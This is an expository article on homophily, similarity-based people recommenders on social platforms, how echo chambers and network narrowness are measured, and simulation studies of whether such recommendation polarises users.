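# Similarity-based recommendation, the range of views people encounter, and whether random peer suggestions widen it

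## Similarity, recommendation and the range of views people see

Similarity-based recommendation suggests people to a social media user because they share contacts, interests or opinions with that user. The large platforms use it to suggest accounts to follow or befriend. Critics argue that it narrows the range of views people encounter, and one proposed remedy is to include some randomly chosen people among the suggestions. To judge either the criticism or the remedy, it helps to know how similar people are to their contacts without such recommendations.

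### Homophily and its two sources

Connected people tend to resemble each other, a pattern sociologists call homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of research going back to the 1920s, defines it as more frequent contact between similar people than between dissimilar people. The review finds homophily in marriage, friendship, advice at work and who appears together in public. In one US national sample it cites, adults named the people with whom they "discuss important matters". Among those who named at least two, only 8 per cent named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of the mixing that random choice would produce.

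The word "homophily" comes from a 1954 essay on friendship by the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, and the evidence behind it was thinner than its later wide use suggests. Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues (2019) re-examined the archive in *Homophily*. From 1947, a team under Merton surveyed a Pittsburgh housing project with Black and white tenants in nearly equal numbers. The survey had more than a hundred questions, but the essay used the answers to two, on whether Black and white people should live together in such projects and whether they got along in this one. Lazarsfeld and Merton used those answers to classify the tenants as "liberal", "ambivalent" or "illiberal". Tenants also named their three closest friends.

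Liberals made up 34 per cent of the white tenants but 45 per cent of white liberals' friends. Illiberals were only slightly overrepresented among illiberals' friends, at 24 per cent compared with 21 per cent of the white tenants. Most friendships in the project crossed the categories. The essay covered only white tenants because 88 per cent of the Black tenants had given liberal answers, which left Lazarsfeld and Merton too few of the other types to compare.

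The essay also separated status homophily (likeness in race, age, education and so on) from value homophily (likeness in attitudes and beliefs). Value homophily is the one that matters for the range of views a person meets, but the two are hard to separate. Adults tend to associate with people who share their politics, but McPherson and colleagues think it unclear whether politics itself draws them together or whether other shared characteristics do, with political agreement as a by-product.

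Homophily comes both from people's preference for similar others and from the make-up of the pool they choose from. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, call these choice homophily and induced homophily. In their example, if most high school teachers are women and most investment bankers are men, teachers will mostly know women and bankers will mostly know men, even if nobody in either job cares about the sex of their colleagues.

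McPherson and colleagues make a slightly different distinction. Their baseline homophily is the similarity that random mixing in the population would produce, and their inbreeding homophily is any similarity beyond that. Inbreeding homophily can reflect people's preferences, but a segregated school or workplace also raises it, even if no one prefers similar people, so a high level doesn't show that people are avoiding those unlike them.

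People's preference for similar others and the settings that bring similar people together also reinforce each other. Kossinets and Watts studied a year of e-mail among 30,396 students, staff and others at a large US university, matching about seven million messages to records of courses and departments. Similar people were more likely than average to start writing to each other, but new ties mostly formed between people who already shared a contact (triadic closure) or a class or other group. Those groups were fairly uniform, partly because of people's earlier choices. Kossinets and Watts conclude that, over many rounds, a modest preference for similar others can grow into striking separation. This happened over e-mail, which doesn't recommend new contacts, so a narrow network alone doesn't show that an algorithm caused it.

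In an unpublished 1949 manuscript, Merton, Marie Jahoda and Patricia Salter put more weight on circumstances than the famous essay did. Kurgan and colleagues quote its claim that homophily is "not a fixed tendency" and depends on social conditions. Later work has mostly dropped this qualification, and network science now simply presumes that similarity breeds connection, as Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021) complain in *Living In/difference; or, How to Imagine Ambivalent Networks*. The qualification matters to platform designers because the pool of available contacts is the part of homophily they can change.

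### What a recommender does

A recommender is an algorithm that selects which posts or people to show a user. The legal definition in the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*, is broader and covers any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or decide its order and prominence, including search results.

Two kinds of recommender matter here. A feed ranker orders posts, and its decisions are short-lived, since a post it ranks first today is gone tomorrow. A people recommender suggests accounts to follow or befriend, usually under a label such as "Who to follow". Its effects last longer because one accepted suggestion can bring in posts for years. It also changes which posts the feed ranker can choose from, at least on platforms where the feed draws mainly on followed accounts.

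Real systems for recommending people to connect with are complicated, but Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) reduce them to two rules in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*. Structural similarity counts shared contacts, so someone who knows twelve of your friends ranks above someone who knows one. Opinion similarity compares what people think or like, which a platform has to infer from their behaviour. Meta, X and LinkedIn all say publicly that they use shared connections and common interests, which correspond roughly to the two rules.

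Only opinion similarity uses people's views, but counting shared contacts isn't reliably neutral. If your friends mostly agree with you, and their friends mostly agree with them, then a friend of a friend probably agrees with you too, so this method will tend to recommend people who share your views.

### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

People use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. An echo chamber is a network in which people mostly meet views like their own. A filter bubble is a narrow selection of content that an algorithm's personalisation produces.

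The worry about both is older than the platforms. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined a newspaper called "The Daily Me", tailored to one reader's interests, with a knob for turning the personalisation up or down (the passage is in a database of early internet predictions at Elon University). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the phrase as a warning, and in *The Polarization of Extremes*, Sunstein (2007) argued that readers no longer had to build a Daily Me themselves, because others could build it for them from what "people like you" tend to like. The activist Eli Pariser named the algorithmic version the "filter bubble", and described it in The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) as "the personal universe of information that you live in online".

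An echo chamber and a filter bubble can each exist without the other. The e-mail users at the university could drift into an echo chamber with no algorithm involved. Somebody with a very mixed set of friends could still be in a filter bubble if the feed ranker buries posts from the friends who are unlike them. Suggesting new people might weaken an echo chamber, but it will do little for a user whose feed ranker then hides those people's posts.

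### The feedback loop

The more serious criticism of recommenders is that their effects build up. Past choices inform the suggestions, which shape new ties, and those ties inform the next suggestions.

In an invented example, Nadia lives in a town that is arguing over whether to close its main street to cars. She is in favour, and so are 35 of the 40 local people she follows on a social platform. The people recommender looks for accounts that many of those 40 already follow, and most of the account holders also want the street closed. Nadia follows a few of them, and the next round of suggestions starts from the longer list. The feed ranker runs a similar loop with posts, using her taps and likes.

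Repeated recommendations do not necessarily narrow Nadia's list. The list narrows if the suggested accounts are more one-sided than the list they came from, or if she picks the ones she agrees with. If seven in eight of the people she adds are in favour, the proportion in favour stays at seven in eight. It could even fall if the recommender found a few well-connected opponents.

Few studies directly observe the whole feedback loop. Sadiq and Shukla (2026), in *Consensus or conflict*, reviewed 60 studies published between 2020 and 2025 on recommenders and the views people encounter. Only some of them traced the feedback itself, while others examined one part of the loop or discussed it as a concept. One author coded the studies and the other checked the coding, so another pair of readers might classify some differently. The scarcity is not surprising, because observing the loop requires following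 the same users and the same recommender over many rounds, and most studies cover a short period.

### Two claims and four outcomes

One claim to test is that similarity-based recommendation narrows the range of views people encounter, compared with what they would encounter without it. The comparison matters because homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, would leave most people with fairly like-minded contacts anyway.

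The widening claim is that random suggestion increases the range of views people encounter. It grew out of Sunstein's (2001) argument in *Democracy and the Internet* that a democracy needs people to run into material they would not have chosen, as they do when they turn the pages of a city paper or walk past a protest. Random suggestion is cruder than either. It picks people by chance from a pool, without regard to similarity, so its effect depends heavily on the pool. Strangers drawn from Nadia's town will disagree about the street, while those drawn from her friends' friends mostly won't.

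Whether similarity-based recommendation narrows the range of views people see is a separate question from whether random suggestions widen it. Nadia's list might be narrow entirely because of her own taste, and random suggestions might still broaden it. Or the recommender might have narrowed her list, and random suggestions might not help because she ignores every stranger she is shown.

Because of that last possibility, it matters which of four outcomes a study measured: what the platform offers, what the user accepts, what the user sees, or whether the user's opinion changes. Suppose Nadia's platform switches for a month to random suggestions drawn from the whole town, which is evenly split.

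Her suggestions change at once, and 10 of the 20 are now people who want to keep the cars. Anyone who measured only the suggestions would conclude that the change had worked very well.

Nadia does not accept every suggestion. She follows six of the people who agree with her and two of those who don't, then unfollows one of the two within a week. This is realistic, since McPherson and colleagues report that ties between dissimilar people break up at a higher rate. She now follows 47 people, of whom six oppose the closure instead of five, so the share of opponents has risen from 12.5 per cent to 12.8. Simulations often leave out this step. In Dantas Franco and colleagues' model, every user accepts every suggestion, which is a reasonable way to isolate the recommender's effect but does not predict well what Nadia will do.

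The opponent she kept is a butcher, who posts 30 times that month. Her feed ranker has learned that she taps on cycling posts, and it shows her four of the butcher's posts. Three are about sausages. The fourth, about deliveries, is the only argument against the closure that she sees from a new contact that month. Disagreement can also go unseen between offline friends. According to research reviewed by McPherson and colleagues, people tend to assume that their friends agree with them, when in fact the areas of disagreement never come up. A tie to someone with a different view gives a person the opportunity to hear it but doesn't ensure that they will.

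A change in her opinion is the hardest to establish. Before the month, she rated the street closure 5 out of 5. Afterwards she might rate it 4, having thought about the deliveries. She might still rate it 5, or rate it 5 and feel more strongly about it than before. She might also keep her rating but think better of butchers, which is a worthwhile change but not a change of opinion about the closure.

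Similarity between friends is also easy to mistake for influence. Friends who hold the same view may have persuaded each other, or they may have become friends because they already agreed. When researchers began following teenagers over time in the 1970s, they found that friends' similarity in things like schoolwork and marijuana use came more from choosing similar friends than from friends changing each other.

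Talking with like-minded people can still make opinions more extreme. Sunstein describes a 2005 experiment in Colorado that put about 60 people into small groups, some of liberals from Boulder and others of conservatives from Colorado Springs, to discuss civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty. After 15 minutes of discussion, nearly all the groups held more extreme views than before, according to their members' anonymous answers. This is decent evidence that the effect can be quick, but these people were talking to each other in groups that researchers had put together, which is very different from scrolling past a post. For recommenders themselves, Sadiq and Shukla found more extensive and more direct evidence on what people are exposed to than on whether their attitudes polarise, where results were mixed.

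## How to measure how narrow a network or feed is

To measure how narrow a network or feed is, researchers have to decide what to count, how to tell which side an account or post is on, and what to compare the result with. Researchers who make different choices can study the same platform and disagree about whether its users are in echo chambers.

### What to count

Follow lists are the easiest thing to count, but they record only what a user could see. Ravi, an invented user, follows 100 accounts, of which 60 are on his own political side, 25 are neutral and 15 are on the other side. In one week those accounts publish 460 posts. His feed ranker shows him 200 of them, and he reads 40.

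| | Own side | Neutral | Other side | Own-side share | Other-side share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts followed | 60 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 15% |
| Posts published | 300 | 100 | 60 | 65% | 13% |
| Posts shown | 150 | 35 | 15 | 75% | 7.5% |
| Posts read | 34 | 4 | 2 | 85% | 5% |

All four rows describe the same user. The own-side share rises partly because accounts on his side post a little more, and partly because of the ranker and which posts he stops to read.

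A common error is to measure potential exposure and draw conclusions about actual exposure. How misleading this is depends on the platform. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, a survey of definitions and metrics, that WeChat's feed consists mostly of friends' posts, while recommenders choose what appears on TikTok and YouTube. A WeChat contact list is therefore a fair guide to what someone sees, unlike a TikTok follow list.

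Wang and colleagues measure the posts a user is shown with the cross-cutting ratio, C / T, where T is the number of posts the user saw and C is the number from the other side. Ravi's is 15/200, or 7.5 per cent. They also define "exposure bias" as 1 − C / T, and take a value near 1 as a sign that the user is insulated from dissent. This doesn't work well for people who see a lot of neutral material, because a feed of only weather reports would have an exposure bias of 1, the same as a feed of only the user's own party's posts.

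### How to label an account or a post

Asking people is the most direct way to learn their views, but nobody can survey every account that Ravi follows. So researchers mostly infer views from the language of people's posts, from what they like and repost, or with a classifier, a program trained on examples already labelled with their politics.

Researchers can label sources or individual posts, and the results differ. Only one of the butcher's four posts in Nadia's feed was about the street closure. A researcher who labels accounts would count all four as posts from the other side, while a researcher who labels posts would count only that one.

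Classifiers also make mistakes, and random mistakes make a network look more mixed than it is. Suppose a classifier puts one account in five on the wrong side. Ravi's network has 75 accounts besides the neutral ones, and 60 of them are really on his side. The classifier labels 48 of those 60 correctly and wrongly adds 3 of the 15 opponents, so his measured own-side share is 68 per cent instead of 80. It also puts one in five users like Ravi on the wrong side, and their measured share is 32 per cent. Averaged across many such users, a true share of 80 per cent is measured as about 61.

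*Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (2018) shows how much misclassified accounts can distort estimates of homophily in test networks. When 20 per cent of accounts were misclassified and true homophily was 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, the estimates were 0.35 too low on average.

Classifier errors can also cluster. Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2020), in *Going beyond accuracy*, give the example of a classifier that guesses gender from first names and codes every Leslie as a woman, even in a community where most Leslies are men. They simulated networks of 4,000 people in which connected people shared traits that the classifier couldn't observe. The usual method, which labels each account separately, underestimated homophily by 10 to 20 per cent. Giving the classifier each account's number of connections cut the shortfall to about 3 per cent. Errors can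 also push the estimate up, for instance if the classifier errs one way for well-connected accounts and the other way for everyone else. They conclude that a classifier that is good at labelling individuals may still be bad at measuring homophily.

### The like-minded share and the E-I index

The simplest measure is the like-minded share, H:

H = ties to one's own side / all ties

Ravi's is 60/100, or 0.6. Without the neutral accounts it is 60/75, or 0.8.

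The E-I index takes the external ties (E), subtracts the internal ones (I), meaning those to a person's own side, and divides by the total:

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index runs from −1, when all of a person's ties are to their own side, to +1, when none are. If Ravi's neutral accounts count as external, he has 40 external ties and 60 internal ones, so his index is (40 − 60)/100 = −0.2, meaning that accounts on his side outnumber all the others by 20 in every hundred. If a researcher drops the neutral accounts, his index is (15 − 60)/75 = −0.6, meaning that accounts on his side outnumber the opponents' by 60 in every hundred that take a side.

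Both figures are correct. The first puts a gardening account in the same category as an opponent, while the second leaves out a quarter of the accounts Ravi follows. Someone who saw −0.2 in one paper and −0.6 in another could conclude that the second network was much narrower, so it is worth checking how the researchers counted neutral accounts before comparing the figures.

The E-I index is the like-minded share on a different scale (it equals 1 − 2H), and it has the same defect. An index of 0 doesn't mean random mixing, because the formula ignores group sizes, as Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) explain in *Homophily in Complex Networks*. In a town where nine people in ten share Ravi's view, he would reach 0 only if half his contacts came from the one in ten who don't.

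### Comparing with chance

The sociologist James Coleman published a correction for this in 1958. The Coleman index compares the like-minded share with f, the own side's share of the population:

C = (H − f) / (1 − f), if H is at least f

C = (H − f) / f, if H is below f

A value of 0 means a person's ties match the population, 1 means they all go to the person's own side, and −1 means none do. Ravi's side is 50 per cent of the population, so his index is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, which puts him a fifth of the way from following people at random to following only his own side.

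The same 100 accounts would give a different index in a population with a different mix of sides. If Ravi's side were 20 per cent of the population, his index would be 0.5. If it were 75 per cent, his index would be −0.2, because he would be following fewer people on his own side than expected by chance.

The researcher also has to treat neutrals the same way in the population as in the follow list. Suppose the half of the population that isn't on Ravi's side splits evenly between neutrals and opponents. Ravi's side then makes up two thirds of the people who take a side, so the index without neutrals is (0.8 − 0.667) / 0.333 = 0.4. Combining the 0.8 with the original 50 per cent would wrongly give 0.6.

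Chance also affects the index, so one person's index is weak evidence unless they follow many accounts. If Ravi had picked his 100 accounts at random from an evenly split population, he would have had about a 3 per cent chance of getting 60 or more from his own side. A user who follows 10 accounts, 6 of them from their own side, has the same index of 0.2, but random choice would produce an index at least that high about 38 per cent of the time.

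Coleman designed the index for groups, and the usual version pools the ties of all members. One group can be more closed than another. In the school class that the software package netseg uses as its example, the index is 0.91 for the boys and 0.79 for the girls. People don't form ties with themselves, so the exact chance level for a group of n people in a population of N is (n − 1) / (N − 1), as in *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (2026). In a class of 20 with 10 girls, each girl has 9 girls among her 19 classmates, so the chance level for girls is 47 per cent instead of 50. On a platform with millions of users, the difference is negligible.

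Pooling everyone's ties lets people with many ties dominate the result. If one person follows 10 accounts, all on their own side, and another follows 990, half of them on their own side, the pooled like-minded share is about 50 per cent, but the average of the two people's shares is 75 per cent. Berry and colleagues use the average for this reason. It is probably better for describing a typical user's network.

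Even with the correction, the Coleman index doesn't show how strongly people prefer their own side. Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2024), in *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities*, generated artificial networks in which they set that preference and made one group smaller than the other. When both groups were equally active, the index was too high for the majority and too low for the minority. Changing how many links minority members formed also shifted the index, because a small group that forms many links is more visible than its size suggests.

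Their alternative keeps each group's total number of connections fixed and calculates how often each possible number of cross-group links would arise by chance. It then estimates the strength of preference that makes the observed number most likely, with a margin of error. They tried it on co-authorship records in computer science and physics and found that gender homophily fell as the share of women rose, a trend that assortativity, a standard measure, did not detect.

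The raw share is still useful because it shows how much of a person's network is on their own side, regardless of the population's make-up. If Ravi's side is 90 per cent of both the population and his list, his Coleman index is 0 because his network is no narrower than the population around him, but he still hears very little from the other side.

### Opinion distance

The measures so far put people on sides. Opinion distance, D, uses ratings instead. It is the average gap between a person's rating, x, and the ratings y of the k people they follow or see:

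D = (|x − y₁| + |x − y₂| + … + |x − yₖ|) / k

Suppose Ravi rates a policy 5 out of 5. He follows 60 people on his own side who also rate it 5, 25 neutrals who rate it 3 and 15 opponents who rate it 1. His opinion distance, the average gap between his rating and theirs, is (60 × 0 + 25 × 2 + 15 × 4) / 100 = 1.1. If he instead followed 100 people drawn at random from the same population, which is half on his side, a quarter neutral and a quarter opposed, the distance would be 1.5 on average.

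Opinion distance needs a separate chance baseline for each person. If a population is spread evenly over ratings from 1 to 5, someone at 5 is on average 2 points from everyone else and someone at 3 is only 1.2 points away, so moderates will appear to have narrower networks even if everyone mixes at random.

An average also doesn't show the range of views. If a woman rates the policy 3 and all her contacts rate it 4, her opinion distance is 1. It is also 1 if a quarter of her contacts rate the policy 1, half rate it 3 and a quarter rate it 5, even though she then encounters the full range of opinion. It therefore helps to report the spread of the ratings too.

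Wang and colleagues define an isolation index as the gap between a person's own view and the average view in their feed, plus the variance of the views in that feed multiplied by a weight the researcher chooses. Both parts are small for someone who sees only posts they agree with, so the index falls as isolation rises, despite its name.

### Structural measures

Other measures look only at who follows whom. Density is the share of possible ties that exist. Among n accounts with L follow ties between them,

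density = L / (n(n − 1))

Reciprocity is the share of those ties that the other person returns. Ravi's 100 accounts could have 9,900 ties among themselves. If 990 exist, the density is 0.1, and if 594 of those are returned, the reciprocity is 0.6.

Researchers like these measures because they don't require labeling anyone's views, but this also means they can't show what a network's members think. A dense network probably means that the same people's posts keep appearing, but those people could still disagree, as members of a large family might about politics. In an audit of Twitter's people recommender, network structure and political make-up diverged.

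Some structural scores are meant to detect opposing camps without labels. An algorithm splits the network in two, and the score measures how separate the halves are. The random-walk controversy score, for example, models a reader who moves at random from account to account along the ties. It compares the chance that the reader ends on the side where they started with the chance that they cross over. A score of 0 should mean no separation and 1 complete separation.

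The splitting algorithm will find two halves in almost any network. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, tested eight polarization scores, including the E-I index, and none reliably gave zero for random networks. They also examined 203 networks of Twitter users, most of them from the 2019 Finnish election. To check these real networks, they shuffled the ties at random while keeping each account's number of connections the same.

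A network of tweets about a 2015 British election debate scored 0.57 on the random-walk measure. Its shuffled versions averaged 0.27, so about half the score came from the network's size and how its connections were spread across accounts. A Finnish network around the hashtag #translaw scored higher, at 0.68, but its shuffled versions averaged 0.74. A few very well-connected accounts can keep the imaginary reader on one side, whether or not the network is divided. Comparing only the raw scores would wrongly suggest that the Finnish network was more polarised.

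Adjusting each of the eight scores for its value on shuffled versions of the same network made it 38 to 220 per cent better at telling polarised networks from the rest. Most of the adjusted scores did better than the best unadjusted one, so the adjustment mattered more than the choice of score.

### How the definition shapes the finding

Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, compared 129 studies to find out why the field disagrees about whether echo chambers exist. They attributed much of the disagreement to differences in measurement and to regional, political, cultural and platform-specific biases. Studies that measured homophily or used computational methods often found support for echo chambers, while studies of the content people are exposed to tended not to.

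One likely reason is that a network study usually covers a single platform, while its users also watch television and talk to colleagues. Exposure can also be narrower than the network, as it was in Ravi's case. The split may help explain why Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues (2022), who reviewed the literature in *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, concluded that echo chambers are much rarer than people commonly assume and found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis.

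Definitions vary a great deal even among people who count the same things. Wang and colleagues find no agreed definition of an echo chamber. Their own formal definition requires that all of a user's contacts hold views close to the user's, with the researcher deciding how close, and that the feed come from those contacts. Ravi, with his 15 opponents, is far from meeting this definition. Someone with 99 like-minded contacts and one opponent doesn't meet it either.

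At the other extreme, *Echo chamber effects on short video platforms* (Gao, Liu and Gao, 2023) studied Douyin, TikTok and Bilibili. It counted a group of users as an echo chamber if they had commented on at least two videos on the same topic, and it included anyone they had tagged. The topics included Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and a new album by the singer Jay Chou. The study reported that like-minded groups dominated interaction on Douyin and Bilibili.

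The study measured people's leanings by having a language model score each comment from negative to positive. An angry comment about Pelosi's visit would score as negative whether its writer opposed the visit or was fed up with its critics. The study then sorted the groups into positive, negative and "controversial" echo chambers. A group was "controversial" if neither sentiment had a majority, so a group whose members disagree with each other can count as an echo chamber.

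## How similarity-based suggestions narrow a network

A people recommender that favours similar people only slightly can still narrow a network through the feedback loop. Most research on how this happens uses simulations. A program gives a few hundred imaginary people opinions and contacts, then repeatedly suggests new contacts by one rule and changes opinions by another. Some newer simulations replace the opinion rule with language models. Simulations can show what a recommender would do if people followed the rules, but not whether they do.

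### The two suggestion rules

Dantas Franco and colleagues express both kinds of similarity, in opinions and in shared contacts, as formulas much simpler than the platforms' real recommenders.

Under the opinion rule, the chance that the recommender suggests candidate j to person i is

H(i, j) = d(i, j)^−β / (the sum of d(i, k)^−β over all candidates k)

Here d(i, j) is the gap between the two people's opinions, the candidates are all the people i isn't yet connected to, and β is the strength of the rule. The minus sign gives small gaps large chances. With three candidates, the chances are:

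| Opinion gap | Strength 0 (random) | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 15% | 4% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 8% | 1% |

At strength 1, the weights are 10, 2 and 1 (1/0.1, 1/0.5 and 1/1), so the closest candidate gets 10/13 of the total weight. At strength 2, the weights are 100, 4 and 1.

The mix of suggestions also depends on how many candidates there are at each distance. If there were ten people at a gap of 1.0 for each person at 0.1, a rule of strength 1 would suggest people at the two distances equally often. The same recommender can therefore give quite mixed suggestions to someone with an unusual opinion and very uniform ones to someone with a common opinion.

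The shared-contacts rule has the same form, with c(i, j), the number of contacts two people share, in place of the gap:

S(i, j) = c(i, j)^η / (the sum of c(i, k)^η over all candidates k)

The recommender suggests candidates with a probability proportional to the number of contacts they share with the user, raised to a power η that sets the strength of the preference for similarity. If three candidates share 12, 3 and 1 contacts with a user, their chances of being suggested are 75, 19 and 6 per cent when η is 1. When η is 2, the first candidate's chance rises to 94 per cent. This rule automates triadic closure, the tendency of people to connect with their contacts' contacts, so the recommender speeds up something people already do.

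Dantas Franco and colleagues mix the two rules with a weight, ρ, between 0 and 1:

chance of a suggestion = ρH + (1 − ρ)S

The shared-contacts rule as written above would never suggest a stranger, meaning someone who shares no contacts with the user. To prevent this, the model adds a little noise, ε, by replacing c with c(1 − 2ε) + ε, and does the same to the opinion gap. With ε at 0.01 and strength at 1, someone who shares 12 contacts with the user is still about 1,200 times as likely to be suggested as any given stranger. With ε at 0.1, the ratio falls to 97 to 1, and under the opinion rule the chance of suggesting the closest of the three candidates in the table falls from 77 per cent to 64 per cent.

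Dantas Franco and colleagues tried noise levels from 0.0001 to 0.1 in their *Supplementary Material*. Polarisation was virtually the same at all levels up to 0.01 but changed considerably at 0.1, when suggestions became more random. This noise isn't the same as reserving a few slots for random people, but the result suggests that a very small amount of randomness may have no effect.

### One user over several rounds

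Omar, an invented user, has just joined a platform in a town evenly split over an argument. He follows ten local people, five from each side. The opinion gap between Omar and people on his side is 0.5, and the gap between him and his opponents is 1.5. In each round he accepts one suggestion and drops one of his ten earlier contacts at random. Dantas Franco and colleagues use this rule to keep the number of ties constant.

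At strength 1, a person on his side is three times as likely to come up as an opponent, so 75 per cent of his suggestions are from his own side. At strength 2, the ratio is nine to one and the figure is 90 per cent. Leaving aside the ties that other people make with him, his expected own-side share is:

| Rounds | Random | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 60% | 66% |
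| 10 | 50% | 66% | 76% |
| 20 | 50% | 72% | 85% |
| Many | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Omar's list narrows quickly at first and then levels off, because it can't become more one-sided than the suggestions that feed it. A preference for similar people doesn't completely separate people by itself, at least while everyone's opinions don't change. If the two sides drift apart, so that the gaps become 0.25 and 1.75, the ceilings rise to 88 and 98 per cent. The loop could therefore become serious if narrower contacts change opinions and the new opinions make the next suggestions narrower still.

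The shared-contacts rule behaves differently because it depends on the existing network. Suppose 80 per cent of each townsperson's contacts are already on their own side. Two people on the same side share contacts in proportion to 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, while two opponents share them in proportion to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. At strength 1, 68 per cent of suggestions are therefore from the user's own side. This is more than random choice would give but less than the existing 80 per cent, so people's contact lists become more mixed. At strength 2, the figure is 82 per cent, and the lists become narrower.

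The effect also depends on how one-sided people's lists are to begin with. If lists are only 60 per cent own-side, even strength 2 produces suggestions that are 54 per cent own-side, which dilute the lists. This is a rough calculation from averages, which are a fair guide only if people have enough contacts.

Cinus and colleagues (2022) found a similar dependence in full simulations. Their study is unusual among the ranking studies covered by the review *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* because its algorithm suggests contacts, not posts. They combined several people recommenders with two very different models of how opinions change. The recommenders could strengthen echo chambers significantly, but only in networks that were already considerably homophilous. They made almost no difference in networks that already contained echo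 chambers, presumably because there was little left to narrow. An algorithm could therefore be harmful on one platform but not on another.

### How neighbour averaging moves opinions

Many of these simulations use neighbour averaging, in which people's opinions respond to the average influence of their contacts. In Dantas Franco and colleagues' version, 0 is neutral, the sign gives the side, and a person's next opinion is

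new x = 0.99 × old x + 0.1 × (the average of tanh(0.3y) over the person's contacts)

where y is a contact's opinion. The first term makes people slowly lose interest in a topic nobody mentions. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so an extremist has only limited influence.

Under this rule, people become more extreme when their contacts agree with them and less extreme when their contacts disagree. If a woman at 2 has only contacts who are also at 2, her next opinion is 1.98 + 0.054, or about 2.03. If half her contacts are at 2 and half at −2, their influence cancels out and she moves to 1.98. Sunstein described a similar effect in the Colorado discussion groups, but in the model it is an assumption applied to every contact at every step. The effect also depends on the setting for how controversial the topic is, which is 0.3 here. With the other settings unchanged, any value below 0.1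 would bring a group that agrees back to neutral.

Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) showed in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* that similarity-based recommendation can polarise a population even if the recommender knows nothing about anyone's opinions. Their recommender used only shared contacts, like the Dantas Franco model with ρ set to 0. Preferring candidates with many shared contacts gathers people into tight clusters. People then talk mostly within their own cluster, so a slight lean in one direction can grow, and different clusters can end up on opposite sides. Santos and colleagues call these clusters "inadvertent echo chambers" because nobody in the model is trying to avoid disagreement.

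Dantas Franco and colleagues compared the two rules in populations of 100 people, averaging 50 runs for each combination of settings. Both rules split the population once they were strong enough. When the opinion rule dominated, the split came at a strength of about 1 and usually produced two camps of similar size with no ties between them. When shared contacts dominated, the split required a strength above 1 and produced one large, tightly knit majority and many small opposing groups, each cut off from the rest. The pattern was much the same in populations of 300.

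*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) found a similar difference with an adaptive voter model, in which people change their connections as well as their opinions. In one version people could connect to anyone who shared their opinion, and in the other only to friends of friends. The friend-of-a-friend version ended up more polarised, and its network broke into many separate pieces instead of the usual two.

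Adding a little of the shared-contacts rule to the opinion rule made opinions less extreme, even though the results above make shared contacts look like the worse rule. Dantas Franco and colleagues set the opinion rule to a high strength of 4 and kept the shared-contacts rule weak, with a strength below 1. Opinions were least extreme when the opinion rule had somewhat more than half the weight. The population still had two camps of similar size, but ties between them survived. This may be because, as in the calculation for Omar's town, friends of friends are a more mixed group than friends are at low strength, so suggesting them works against the opinion rule.

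In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021) simulated how real Twitter networks would grow under well-known recommenders, with each user's opinion moving toward the average of their neighbours' opinions. Some recommenders increased polarisation and others reduced it. Because the opinion changes were simulated, the study is better evidence about the initial networks than about how people's views would change.

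### Bounded confidence and unfollowing

Neighbour averaging assumes that people respond to all their contacts, including those they strongly disagree with. Researchers who find this implausible often use bounded confidence instead, in which people respond only to views within a fixed distance of their own. According to the review that covers Cinus and colleagues, Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalisation increases polarisation depends largely on which model of opinion change is used.

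In the simplest bounded confidence model, two people meet at random and move closer together only if their opinions are already close enough. In *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019) changed only who meets whom, making similar people more likely to meet. This increased fragmentation and polarisation, probably because people in the middle no longer drew others together. If people listen only to those within 0.4 of their own opinion, someone at 0 and someone at 0.6 ignore each other, but both listen to someone at 0.3, who can bring them together over time. Such meetings become rare if the algorithm pairs everybody with people whose opinions are nearly identical to their own.

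In the models above, users drop contacts at random or not at all. In *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026), users unfollow people because they disagree with them. The simulation has 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1, each following 15 others. At every step, a user sees posts from the accounts they follow and 10 recommended posts. The user ignores any post 0.45 or more from their own view and moves slightly towards the average of the rest. For example, a user at 0.2 who sees posts at 0.4, 0.6 and −0.5 ignores the last one. The other two average 0.5, which is 0.3 away, so with an influence setting of 0.05 the user moves by 0.05 × 0.3, to 0.215.

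With a certain probability, the user then unfollows one account whose post was too far from their own opinion and follows another whose recommended post was close enough. Users can also repost what they agree with. Zhao and colleagues ran the model with recommenders based on shared contacts and on opinions, in 1,024 combinations of settings with 36 runs each, and used random recommendation as a baseline.

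Segregation happens when people's follow lists fill up with those who agree with them, and polarisation happens when the population's opinions split into distinct groups. Which came first depended mostly on how quickly people changed their minds compared with how quickly they changed their contacts. In two runs with random recommendation and the same unfollowing rate, opinions split first when the influence setting was 0.05, and follow lists segregated first when it was 0.005. When influence and unfollowing were about equally strong, opinion-based recommendation pushed the population towards segregating first.

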